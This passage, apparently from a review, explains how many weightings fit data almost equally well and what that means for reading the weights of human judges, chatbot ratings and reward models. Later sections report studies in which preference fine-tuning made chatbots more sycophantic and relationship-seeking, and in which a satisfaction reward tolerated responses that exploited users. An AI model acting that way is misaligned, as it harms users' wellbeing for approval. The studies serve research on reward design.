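bⱼ ± 1.96 × √((1 − R²)(R⁻¹)ⱼⱼ/(n − k − 1)),

with n cases and k attributes. Overlap between attributes widens both this interval and the near-optimal range, but only the confidence interval depends on the number of cases. In the example with three equal weights and a loss of 0.01, the two coincide at about 160 cases. With 16,000 cases the confidence interval narrows to ±0.013, while the near-optimal range is still ±0.135. Additional cases show more precisely which weights are best, but the alternatives still predict almost as well.

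The confidence interval can also be wider than the fungible range. For the 200 students, it extends about 0.15 either side of the best weight for reading, compared with 0.10 for the fungible range. Pek, Chalmers and Monette, in *On the Relationship Between Confidence Sets and Exchangeable Weights* (2016), recommend considering both, because the confidence interval concerns uncertainty in estimating the weights and the fungible range concerns uncertainty in interpreting them.

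The near-optimal range matters to someone who wants to infer how the outcome came about, because a small flaw in the model may shift the best weights. Someone who only wants the best predictions from unlimited data can ignore it. The range shows how easily the best weights can shift, but it may not contain the true weights. In the earlier example, the model lacked one of two attributes with a correlation of 0.8, and the best weight on the other rose from its true value of 0.4 to 0.72. Using the true weight instead would reduce the explained variance by 0.10, so a near-optimal set that allows a smaller reduction than this would exclude it.

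The near-optimal set limits what a reader can infer about the judges from a reward model's weights, because other weights would have fitted the judges' choices almost as well. It does not cast doubt on the model's own exchange rates when its weights are known.

### Importance across many kinds of model

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how very different models can predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

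The near-optimal set usually has no exact formula outside least squares. For logistic regression, the set is convex, so any weight vector on the straight line between two near-optimal ones is also near-optimal. Dong and Rudin, in *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019), approximate this set with an ellipsoid. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) does the same for models that add up a separate curve for each attribute. On the FICO credit-risk dataset, its ellipsoid had to grow by only about 5% per dimension to cover the true set.

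Many models have no weights to compare, so researchers need another measure of importance. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) use model reliance, which is how much a model's error rises when they scramble an attribute's values across cases so that the values no longer carry information. Model class reliance is their term for the lowest and highest model reliance across the near-optimal set.

In the example with three equal weights, scrambling one attribute raises the mean squared error of the best composite by 2 × 0.3², or 0.18. Among all composites that lose at most 0.01, the rise ranges from 0.076 to 0.324. The largest rise is more than four times the smallest, while the largest weight on that attribute is 2.6 times the smallest.

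Separate ranges don't show which values can occur together. Dong and Rudin therefore plot every near-optimal model as a point whose coordinates are the importance of each attribute. In the example, no near-optimal composite relies heavily on all three attributes at once. Donnelly, Katta, Rudin and Browne (2023) resample the data, find the near-optimal set for each sample, and record how often each level of importance occurs. Laberge and colleagues (2023) keep only the statements about importance on which every near-optimal model agrees, which rules out any statement about the order of the three equal weights.

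### Recent results for trees, sparse models and genes

Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) note in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that a dataset with ten yes-or-no attributes can have more than 10¹² near-optimal trees, even when depth is limited to four. Their algorithm lists the near-optimal trees from best to worst.

To see how many trees an analyst needs, they resampled each of 29 datasets 20 times and ranked the attributes by importance using the best tree, the best 100 trees and the best 10,000. The top five attributes from the best 100 trees agreed closely with those from the best 10,000 (an overlap index of at least 0.8) on 26 datasets, and the top five from the best tree did so on 19. The full rankings were less stable. The rank correlation with the ranking from 10,000 trees was at least 0.7 on 17 datasets for the best 100 trees and on 5 for the best tree.

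These results are weak evidence of how much individual trees differ, because Arslan and colleagues measured importance by how much worse a whole group of top trees gets when an attribute is unavailable. If an attribute has a close substitute, removing the attribute does little harm, even if many of the trees use it.

In *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, Liu and Lodi (2026) collect near-optimal linear and logistic models that use only a few attributes. One of their simulated datasets has 1,000 attributes, of which only every hundredth affects the outcome. Neighbouring attributes correlate at 0.9, and the correlation falls with distance. Liu and Lodi saved the 1,000 best models with up to ten attributes, all within 10% of the lowest loss. Nearly all the attributes that these models used most often were ones that affect the outcome, but attribute 599 appeared in place of 600. The two had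 similar importance scores, so Liu and Lodi regard them as nearly interchangeable.

The test was fairly easy in that the ten real signals hardly overlapped, since attributes a hundred places apart have a correlation of only about 0.00003. The data were enough to identify the right neighbourhood each time, but not always the right attribute within it.

Gene studies often report the genes most important to a model as a biological finding. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that use 1,000 genes to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, one for each combination of 100 ways of splitting the data and 100 strengths of a penalty on large weights. Average accuracy was 98.4%, and it differed by only 0.21 percentage points between strongly and weakly penalised models.

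The most important genes nevertheless differed between the two groups. HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important genes in 73 of the 100 splits for the strongly penalised models, and in none for the weakly penalised ones. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for the strongly penalised models and in 87 for the weakly penalised ones.

Researchers commonly try a grid of penalties, average the resulting explanations and report the top genes. Bensmail simulated 350 researchers doing this. On average, the reported panel of 50 genes shared 41 with its closest fitted model. The closest model depended mostly on where the researcher had centred the grid, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between grid centre and closest model. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 panels from a conventional grid.

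Averaging can also produce a gene panel that matches no fitted model. When Bensmail reconstructed a published workflow and refitted it to 20 resamples of its data, the closest refit contained 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged panel, and none of the 50 appeared in all 20 refits.

Strongly penalised models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits, so a margin much stricter than Bensmail's one percentage point would favour them. But under the common one-point margin, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one list of genes to the other.

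### Choosing the margin

The range grows with the square root of δ, so dividing δ by four only halves it. This partly answers the objection that δ is arbitrary and that a large enough margin makes any weight look uncertain.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) proposes a statistical limit for classifiers. It admits a model with a higher error rate if the confidence interval for that rate overlaps with the best model's. If the best model is wrong on 10% of 1,000 test cases, the limit is an error rate of about 14%. With 10,000 test cases, it is about 11%. The margin shrinks as the test set grows, so it shows which models can be told apart with the available data, not how much accuracy a user would give up.

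The choice of margin can also depend on the purpose. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) uses a committee of near-optimal models to choose which cases people should label next. It suggests fitting models on one part of the training data and choosing the margin by their accuracy on the rest, which gives a margin of 0.016 in its example. Arslan and colleagues let the user set the number of models instead of a margin.

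Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, connect the margin to missing attributes. They imagine a separate correct model for each value of the missing attributes and set a limit on how badly any of them could predict across all the observed cases. An analyst who believes little important information is missing can set this limit low. With an allowance for sampling error, the near-optimal set then contains all these models with high probability, provided they belong to the class considered. The guarantee depends on the analyst's limit being correct, which the observed data cannot confirm.

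For linear models, a reader can avoid choosing a margin by calculating how much loss it takes to overturn a conclusion. Weight j first reaches zero at a loss of bⱼ²/(R⁻¹)ⱼⱼ, which is also the explained variance lost by dropping the attribute and refitting the rest. Two weights first become equal at a loss of

(bᵢ − bⱼ)² / ((R⁻¹)ᵢᵢ + (R⁻¹)ⱼⱼ − 2(R⁻¹)ᵢⱼ).

For the students' writing scores, this gives the following:

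| Conclusion | Loss of explained variance that overturns it |
|---|---|
| Reading has more weight than science | 0.0004 |
| Mathematics has more weight than reading | 0.0006 |
| Mathematics has more weight than science | 0.002 |
| Science has a positive weight | 0.023 |
| Reading has a positive weight | 0.032 |
| Mathematics has a positive weight | 0.048 |

Any margin between 0.002 and 0.023 leads to the same conclusion, that all three weights are positive but their order is uncertain.

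### What holds across the whole set

Weights often keep their signs, as they do here, when each attribute adds information that the others don't. Attributes without good substitutes also tend to remain important. In the FICO data, Donnelly and colleagues found that an external estimate of a borrower's risk stayed important as they added attributes. The share of a borrower's accounts with a balance looked important on its own, but its interval included zero once the models contained more attributes. In Bensmail's data, six genes ranked in the top 50 for both strongly and weakly penalised models in at least 99 of the 100 splits.

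Predictions usually change less than weights, although some cases are much more sensitive than others. By the formula for combinations of weights, the prediction for a case with attribute values x can range over x′b ± √(δ·x′R⁻¹x). With the same three equal weights and a loss of 0.01, the prediction for a case one standard deviation above average on all three attributes is 0.90 ± 0.12 standard deviations. For a case two standard deviations above average on one attribute, two below on another and average on the third, it is 0 ± 0.45. Cases like the second are much rarer when the attributes are positively correlated, so they have little influence on overall accuracy.

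*ElliCE* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to advise people who were turned down because of a model's score, such as loan applicants. The method looks for the smallest change in a person's attributes that would raise their score to the threshold under every model in an approximate near-optimal set. To do this, it subtracts the square-root term from the best model's score and requires the result to reach the threshold. The advice then holds even if the models disagree about which attribute matters most.

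## Studies of human judges: recovered weights and stated priorities

When many weight vectors fit a person's judgments about equally well, the person may be able to say which is right. Psychologists have used policy capturing since the 1950s to recover weights from judgments, and soon began comparing those weights with the ones people state. The method spread well beyond psychology, including to medicine, where Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce (1990), in *Clinical Judgment Analysis*, write that such models reveal how much importance doctors attach to each item of clinical or social data.

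### Capturing a policy

A typical study has five steps:

1. The researcher describes every case by the same few numbers and shows the judge nothing else.
2. The judge rates a large number of cases, and later rates them again so that the researcher can measure consistency.
3. The researcher regresses the ratings on the numbers. The fitted weights are the captured policy.
4. The judge states the weights directly, often by dividing 100 points among the attributes.
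5. The researcher compares the two sets of weights.

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) reports on two people who judged the intelligence of 100 others from nine attributes. Judge 15's captured policy, a weighted sum of the attributes, correlated at 0.95 with the ratings. Those ratings had a reliability of 0.88, so the weighted sum reproduced practically everything that was consistent in them. For Judge 18, the correlation was 0.83 and the reliability 0.84, which left 18% of the variance unexplained after a correction for inconsistency. Although the weighted sum fit Judge 18's ratings less well, the 100 points Judge 18 divided among the attributes to show their importance agreed closely with the captured weights, while Judge 15's points differed markedly from them on three of the nine attributes.

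Some of the disagreement may come from the measure. Hoffman did not compare the points with the regression weights themselves but with relative weights:

relative weight = regression weight × correlation with the judgments / explained variance.

Relative weights sum to 1, just as the points that judges divide among attributes sum to 100. But when attributes are correlated, a relative weight can be negative or greater than 1, which a judge can't express by dividing up 100 points. For example, if two attributes have regression weights of 1.06 and −0.44 and correlations of 0.7 and 0.4 with the judgments, their relative weights are 1.32 and −0.32.

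Researchers also disagree about what people should state. Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, compares five schools of research. Some ask people to rate importance directly, others take regression weights as measures of importance, and the decision theorists Keeney and Raiffa deny that their own scaling constants indicate importance. People may also have a different range of cases in mind from the researcher's. Someone who calls mileage the most important feature of a car may be thinking of all the cars on the road, not just those in the study.

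### A formula that need not match the process

Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures, so the formula describes both correctly without distinguishing them. A captured policy likewise describes a person's judgments without showing how the person arrived at them. Hoffman's example is a judge whose ratings fit √(X² + Y² + 2XY). If X and Y are positive, this equals X + Y, so the ratings cannot show which formula the judge computes. Hoffman did not consider this a defect, since a model that predicts judgments is a useful description of them, but it becomes a problem when somebody reads the weights as an account of the judge's reasoning.

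Near ties cause the same difficulty. One of Hoffman's cases, Psychologist D, rated people's sociability from eight personality scales and explained the method. D reported paying attention mainly to extreme scores and treating some scales as pairs that counted only if both were high or both were low. A model built from this description correlated at 0.88 with D's ratings, and a plain weighted sum at 0.91. D had also assigned the pairs more points than the ratings supported. Hoffman wondered whether people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. But D may have followed the complicated rule, with the weighted sum only approximating it, and one psychologist is too few to tell. Given Dawes's test with random weights, a linear model's success is weak evidence of how anyone thinks.

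Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that linear regression can rank two criteria in the wrong order of importance when the true rule is more complex than a weighted sum and some combinations of ratings are much more common than others. Suppose a reviewer's overall score for a paper is the lower of its ratings for soundness and contribution. If contribution is nearly always the lower one, regression gives contribution almost all the weight, although the reviewer treats both criteria alike. In a batch of original but careless papers, soundness would get most of the weight instead.

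Kitch and Shah propose a method that assumes only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score. On hotel reviews, its estimated avoidable error was up to 69% lower than that of linear regression, but this improvement was small compared with the noise in the ratings. A linear model can therefore predict nearly as well as possible and still misrepresent what reviewers value.

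### Whether people know their own weights

Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed the early research in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*. Chen and colleagues cite them for the finding that the weights people report only partly match the weights recovered from their judgments. Many psychologists took such mismatches as a sign that people have limited insight into their own judgments.

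Reilly and Doherty replied with a different test, in which they showed judges the captured policies of several people. The judges could often pick out their own, which suggests that people know more about their policies than they can put into numbers. But recognising a policy may take only rough knowledge. Someone who relied mostly on price can find the one policy dominated by price without knowing whether the weight on price was 0.5 or 0.8.

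Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that comparing recovered weights with stated priorities requires reconstructing the judge's weights twice, once from the judgments and once from the judge's own description. Either reconstruction can be wrong, so a mismatch does not necessarily mean that the judge lacks insight.

The best recent evidence comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they gave each attribute and whether they used certain shortcuts. For each person, the researchers fitted an ordinary weighted sum and several simplified rules, such as relying on a single attribute. The weighted sum fitted best for only 40% of participants.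 Earlier studies assumed everyone used it, and Morris and colleagues think this assumption distorted those studies' estimates of self-knowledge.

The correlation between stated and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. On average, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes. About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82.

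Morris and colleagues also paid observers to infer a participant's weights from that participant's choices. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so participants seem to have known something about their weights that they could not have inferred from their choices alone. But the participants had been told to pay attention to how they chose, and people in everyday life may know less.

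### How much mismatch the flat maximum can produce

Even a judge with perfect self-knowledge would not state exactly the recovered weights, because the researcher estimates them from a limited number of ratings. The size of the mismatch depends on how much the attributes overlap.

Suppose a judge rates 100 cases on nine standardised attributes, giving three of them a weight of 3, three a weight of 2 and three a weight of 1. The weighted sum explains 70% of the variance in the ratings, and the rest is noise. The judge states these weights exactly. The table shows what a researcher would find, on average, if every pair of attributes had the same correlation.

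| Correlation between attributes | Stated weights with recovered weights | Stated composite with recovered composite | Stated composite with equal-weight composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

When attributes correlate at 0.5, the flat maximum and ordinary sampling error could alone produce a correlation of 0.55 between stated and recovered weights. That would look like poor insight, even though the judge has made no mistake. The two sets of weights give nearly the same predictions.

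The last column shows the opposite danger, where a judge who has no idea of the weights gives every attribute the same number of points, yet the resulting predictions still correlate at 0.99 with those from the true weights. Agreement between predictions is therefore poor evidence of insight when attributes overlap. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979) found that predictions from stated weights correlated highly with those from regression when people described an essentially linear policy. That correlation may mean that people knew their weights, or only that the weights had little effect on the predictions.

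*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) compares the weights revealed by parents' choices of schools with the priorities they stated. Replacing the revealed weights with the stated ones would have changed 16% of 2,828 choices. The revealed weights had an average correlation of only 0.39 with parents' ratings of how important each attribute was. The study concludes that parents chose on the basis of different attributes than they thought. But the weights on seven attributes were estimated from only about 14 choices per parent, so they could have large sampling errors. The 16% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many choices equal weights would have changed. If equal weights would also have changed about 16%, the stated weights were no better than weighting every attribute equally, but if they would have changed 40%, parents knew a good deal about how they chose.

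Overlap may also be one reason Morris and colleagues found a lower correlation for films than for homes. They varied the attributes of the homes experimentally, but took the films from a database of real ones, where a good plot probably tends to go with good dialogue. The two studies also differed in other ways, and fewer people relied on a single attribute when choosing films.

The flat maximum can explain a mismatch between recovered weights and stated priorities only if the mismatch disappears with more judgments or with attributes that vary independently. It cannot explain a mismatch that arises because the researcher and the judge mean different things by the same attribute.

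### What people say they value in chatbots and what they reward

Chen and colleagues examined that last possibility using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In their sample, 1,396 people first rated how important seven attributes of AI responses were to them, such as safety, creativity and factuality. They then held a median of six conversations each. At the start of every conversation, up to four of 21 language models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. This gave 29,347 rated answers. Because the study compares answers to the same prompt, differences between people or requests cannot explain the differences in ratings.

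If stated priorities match behaviour, a person who considers safety especially important should reward safer responses more than others do. Chen and colleagues tested this with three measures of each attribute:

| Measure of the attribute | Example for safety | Extra rating points for those who prioritise the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| One text feature chosen to match the survey question | Number of cautionary phrases | 0.00 |
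| Combination of twelve text features, weighted to predict perceptions | Features that go with a response seeming safe | 0.33 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response | How safe others found that model's responses | 0.85 |

The figures are averages across the seven attributes, from a model that includes all three measures. Each figure is how much more a person rewards a one-standard-deviation increase in the measure if they rank the attribute one standard deviation higher among their priorities. The difference between 0.85 and 0.00 is statistically clear, but the value for the combined features can't be reliably distinguished from either.

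A researcher who analyzed the ratings using only single text features would have concluded that people do not reward what they say they value, while one who used other people's perceptions would have concluded that they do. The discrepancy seems to come from the text features, most of which were only weakly related to what participants perceived. Cautionary phrases, for example, had almost no association with perceived safety.

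The perception measure has its own weaknesses. It averages over many people and describes a model, not a particular response. Models that did well on one attribute also tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.92. But the measure captures more than general quality. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, the average effect fell from 0.93 (for this measure on its own) to −0.06.

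People rewarded length most, although the survey had not asked about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, and −2.14 for refusals and disclaimers. Longer answers were rated higher even though the models had been instructed to stay under 50 words.

People may prefer longer responses for their apparent substance rather than for length itself, since participants perceived them as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. Length is also easy to notice, and choices alone cannot show whether judges value it or it just catches their attention. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it rose with the length of the prompt. It was only 1.84 in later turns, where people compared two responses from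 the same model.

The choice of attributes also affects which priorities an analyst finds. Differences between models and between positions on the screen explained 19.5% of the variance in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven text features that matched the survey raised this to 22.6%, while adding instead the five that did not match, including length, raised it to 23.1%. The two resulting models predict almost equally well but share no text features, so an analyst would draw entirely different lists of priorities from them. Including all twelve features raises the figure to 25.6%, which means that each set contributes mostly separate information. This near tie is therefore easy to resolve, unlike those between overlapping attributes.

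Some participants asked for shorter or longer answers in their written feedback. Those who more often asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. These requests were more informative than participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes, which did not predict the weight they gave length.

### Real differences that are hard to measure

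The figure of 5.56 is an average, and people differ. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with an estimated standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, about one person in eleven prefers shorter responses, other things being equal. The weight also varied about as much between conversations as between people.

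Yet the weights estimated for individuals were almost completely unreliable. Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately in each half. The correlation between the two estimates averaged 0.02 across features.

This could mean that there are no stable differences, so Chen and colleagues simulated the study with differences of known size. With no differences, the correlation between halves was close to zero. With differences of the estimated size, it was only 0.044 for length, and doubling the differences raised it to 0.133. With so few conversations, one should therefore expect a near-zero correlation whether or not people really differ.

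A statistical test that pools everyone's data did distinguish the two cases. It detected the difference in length weights in all 50 datasets simulated with a difference of the estimated size. The test statistic was 103 in the real data and never exceeded 8 in simulations without stable differences. A less precise method that makes fewer assumptions could not rule out a difference of zero in length weights, so the evidence for stable differences depends partly on the statistical model.

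The Spearman–Brown formula projects how reliability increases with more data. If estimates from about three conversations correlate at 0.044, half of the variation in the estimated length weights would reflect stable differences between people only with roughly 60 conversations per person.

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two responses a person would rate higher. A pooled linear model, with the same weights for everyone, was right 65.8% of the time. The table shows how various changes affected its accuracy.

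| Change to the pooled linear model | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 |
| Add weights learned from the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
| Add the person's written requests from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Replace it with a more flexible pooled model | +1.11 |

The flexible model adds up many small decision trees, so it can represent curved relationships and combinations of features. About a third of its advantage came from fitting directly to pairs of responses, since a linear model fitted that way gained 0.35 points. The rest came from its flexibility, which suggests that a single weighted sum does not fully describe even the average participant.

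The gain of 0.13 points is small mainly because little can be learned about a person from six conversations, so it doesn't show that people want nearly the same things. Knowing everyone's length weight exactly would explain about 3% more of the variance in ratings (0.17², by the formula for the accuracy lost to wrong weights), which is about as much as the seven survey-matched features together add. With six conversations per person, the estimates can capture only about 8% of this potential gain.

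Accuracy in ranking pairs is also an insensitive measure, because a different weight changes the prediction only when two responses are close in score. The weights learned from a person's other conversations did not improve the rankings, but they slightly reduced the error in predicting the ratings.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered the same limit in *PRISM-X*, where they trained models instead of predicting ratings. Two years after the original PRISM study, they invited 530 of its participants back to talk to four language models without knowing which was which. One was a generic model, one received a description of the participant in its prompt, one was fine-tuned on everyone's pooled preferences, and one also adapted to the participant's own past ratings. People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the personalised one was only marginally better than the pooled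 one. The personalised model learned about each person from the same short history, so this result is not independent evidence that people are alike.

Fine-tuning on these preferences also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward such traits in short evaluations but that the traits may be harmful in the long term. Even precise weights recovered from thousands of ratings would describe what people reward in the moment, which may differ from what they would want on reflection.

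## Coefficients read from reward models

An analyst has to infer a reward model's priorities from its parameters and scores. In a typical reward model, no single parameter represents helpfulness or length. Researchers who want readable coefficients therefore build the reward as a weighted sum of named features, put a linear layer on top of a network's internal features, regress a finished model's rewards on features of the text, or write a rubric with a weight for each criterion.

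### Weighted sums of named features

In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) built rewards from thirteen qualities, such as factuality, readability and repetitiveness, plus response length. A language model rated each response on every quality. The researchers standardised the ratings, took the difference between the two responses in each pair, and used a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights to predict people's choices from these differences. The result is a Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward.

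They read each coefficient as the quality's importance for predicting people's judgments. They also fitted the regression separately with ratings from two language models, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Flan-T5-XL. The coefficients changed, but their order stayed the same apart from a few features. This is some evidence that the order does not depend on which model does the rating, though both regressions were fitted to the same choices.

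In another test, Go and colleagues fitted two models, each to a separate set of 10,000 comparisons. They generated up to 256 responses to a prompt, picked the one that the first model scored highest, and checked whether the second model scored it similarly. The two scores stayed much closer than those of two conventional reward models. But similar scores don't show that the weights are similar, especially when features overlap, as readability and ease of understanding do. Comparing the two models' coefficients would have tested that directly.

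*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) automated the choice of features. A language model proposed features that set one response apart from others, and the method kept the 50 that best helped a second model reconstruct the text. GPT-4 then rated responses from 1 to 10 on each feature, and the researchers fitted a linear model, adapting Go and colleagues' procedure. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons between machine-written answers, the largest coefficients were 0.283 for educational content, −0.215 for implying a misunderstanding and 0.206 for clear, distinct sections. Bravansky and colleagues conclude that such coefficients identify the most influential features, but they report them without standard errors or correlations between features.

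They also compared accuracy on new comparisons, including comparisons from SHP, a dataset of answers written by people:

| Features in the model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 chosen by experts | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| 5 found automatically | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| 14 found automatically | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| 50 found automatically | 68.1% | 67.9% |

On HH-RLHF, the expert features and the 50 automatic ones differ in accuracy by less than a percentage point. One model describes people's preferences in terms of helpfulness, factuality and readability, and the other in terms of educational content, section structure and polite acknowledgment. These descriptions may be compatible, since an answer with educational content is probably also more helpful. But the accuracy figures are no reason to prefer either one.

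### A linear layer over internal features

A sparse autoencoder represents a network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained one on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model and put a linear layer on top of it. They then trained the linear layer and the lower half of the network on 80,000 comparisons, keeping the autoencoder fixed. To compute the reward, the linear layer multiplies each feature's activation by its weight and adds the results. The larger version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one response.

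GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from texts that activate it. Zhang and colleagues give these examples:

| Description | Weight |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 |

They conclude from the signs that the model has learned to reward desirable content and penalise undesirable content. They give no ranges for the example coefficients and no weights from a second training run.

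The signs describe the model's arithmetic exactly, but the sizes can't be compared without the activations. If the calculation feature typically has an activation of 20 and the harm feature 2, the calculation feature moves the score about nine times as much, even though its weight is smaller. The sizes may also depend on how long training lasted. Three passes through the data take about 470 steps, at a learning rate of 0.000004. With Adam, the usual optimiser, each step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so no weight could have moved much more than 0.002 from its starting value.

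The feature descriptions are less certain than the weights. The texts that activate the "ethical considerations" feature include a stock closing line that invites further questions, so its positive weight could reflect higher rewards for polite endings as well as for ethics. The texts that activate the "derogatory and offensive" feature include a mild joke set in a bar and advice on using aliases.

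Zhang and colleagues also took the feature most closely associated with safe responses in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the responses in another dataset. The scores of good responses to safety-related prompts rose, while those of all other responses hardly changed. Some increase was inevitable, because raising a weight raises the score wherever the feature is active. But the result also shows that the feature was active mainly where its description implied. This supports reading the weight as part of the model's arithmetic, but doesn't show that predicting people's choices required that weight rather than another.

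A different autoencoder gives a different list of features to weight. When Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on every token instead of only the last token of each sentence, the reward model's overall benchmark score fell from 73.6 to 71.5, but its safety score rose from 91.3 to 92.9. The two models were of similar quality, but someone interpreting the second would have had different features, descriptions and weights to interpret.

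### A regression fitted afterwards

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* estimates coefficients for a reward that was not computed as a weighted sum. The researchers trained chatbots to satisfy simulated users in therapy-style conversations, requests for advice and political discussions. The reward was a language model's prediction of each user's satisfaction. The researchers then regressed this reward on a rating of how far the response exploited the user, for example by encouraging a harmful habit, and on features of the response's wording.

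Plain refusals and phrases urging caution lowered the reward in all three settings. In the therapy and advice settings, referrals to a professional also lowered it, while asking the user a question raised it. In political discussions, contrastive words such as "however" raised it. The researchers conclude that the reward allowed harmful behaviour but did not require it, since a chatbot could also earn reward by harmless means.

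The main text gives the directions of these effects but no ranges or correlations between the features. Warnings, refusals and referrals probably tend to occur together and with low exploitation ratings, so their separate coefficients could be hard to estimate. In the therapy setting, the features together explained only a small part of the reward. But the conclusion depends only on the sign of the coefficient for asking questions, which researchers could test by adding a question to otherwise identical responses.

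### Why equal rubric weights do not give equal influence

Somebody writes down the weights in a rubric, so they don't have to be inferred. An AI judge scores the response on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence depends on both its weight and how the judge scores it.

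Let Yₖ be 1 if a response satisfies criterion k and 0 if it does not. The judge's score Dₖ is the log-probability it assigns to "yes" minus the log-probability it assigns to "no". The score gap Δₖ, which Fan and colleagues call the reward gain, is the average score of responses that satisfy the criterion minus the average score of those that do not. Every score can then be written as

Dₖ = aₖ + ΔₖYₖ + εₖ,

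where aₖ is the average score of responses that fail the criterion, and the error εₖ averages zero both among responses that satisfy it and among those that don't. Multiplying by the weights wₖ and adding up gives

reward = Σ wₖaₖ + Σ wₖΔₖYₖ + Σ wₖεₖ.

The first sum is the same for every response to the prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. In the second sum, satisfying criterion k adds wₖΔₖ to the reward on average. This product of the nominal weight wₖ and the gap Δₖ in the measured value is the criterion's effective weight. If two criteria have equal nominal weights but gaps of 20 and 5, the first has four times the effective weight.

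Fan and colleagues measured the gaps on PointRubric, a dataset that records which criteria each response satisfies. With the small model Mistral-7B as judge, the average gap was 22 and the standard deviation 9.3. Under equal weights, a criterion whose gap is one standard deviation above average therefore counts about 2.5 times as much as one whose gap is one standard deviation below. Turning the scores into yes-or-no verdicts raises this ratio to 3.2. Some of the spread may be noise, because each gap comes from a small group of responses to one prompt.

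Fan and Yoon (2026) found in *MetaRubric* that the gap can be very small even for a yes-or-no judge. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete what the criterion required but keep general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited responses, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. The deletions lowered GPT-4o-mini's average score by only 0.18, so for these edits a criterion with a nominal weight of 3 has an effective weight of about 0.5. Ordinary failures may be easier to notice than these careful edits, which would make the usual gap larger.

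Fan and colleagues found that dividing each score by its gap, using the true labels, usually made rankings worse. The division is the obvious remedy because it makes all satisfied criteria count equally, but dividing by a small gap also magnifies the error in the score. The share of prompts for which the rewards put all the responses in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% for Mistral-7B's raw scores on PointRubric, and from 37.0% to 22.0% for a larger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, on a second dataset.

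Suppose two criteria matter equally, half of all responses satisfy each one, and satisfying one is independent of satisfying the other. The judge's errors have a standard deviation of 5 on both criteria, but the gaps are 20 and 5. The weights that best predict the number of satisfied criteria are equal, which makes the effective weights four to one. That composite explains 50% of the variance. Dividing each weight by its criterion's gap makes the effective weights equal but lowers the explained variance to 32%.

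The best weights for prediction therefore depend on both how much each criterion matters and how well the judge can measure it. Someone who read the effective weights in this example as priorities would conclude that the first criterion is four times as important, when it is only easier for the judge to recognise.

Score gaps also affect what a model learns. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on rubric rewards with equal nominal weights, changing only how they transformed the rubric scores. The model's result on WritingBench, a writing test scored from 10 to 100, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw rubric scores and to 52.2 when they clipped extreme ones.

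### Equal, official and learned weights

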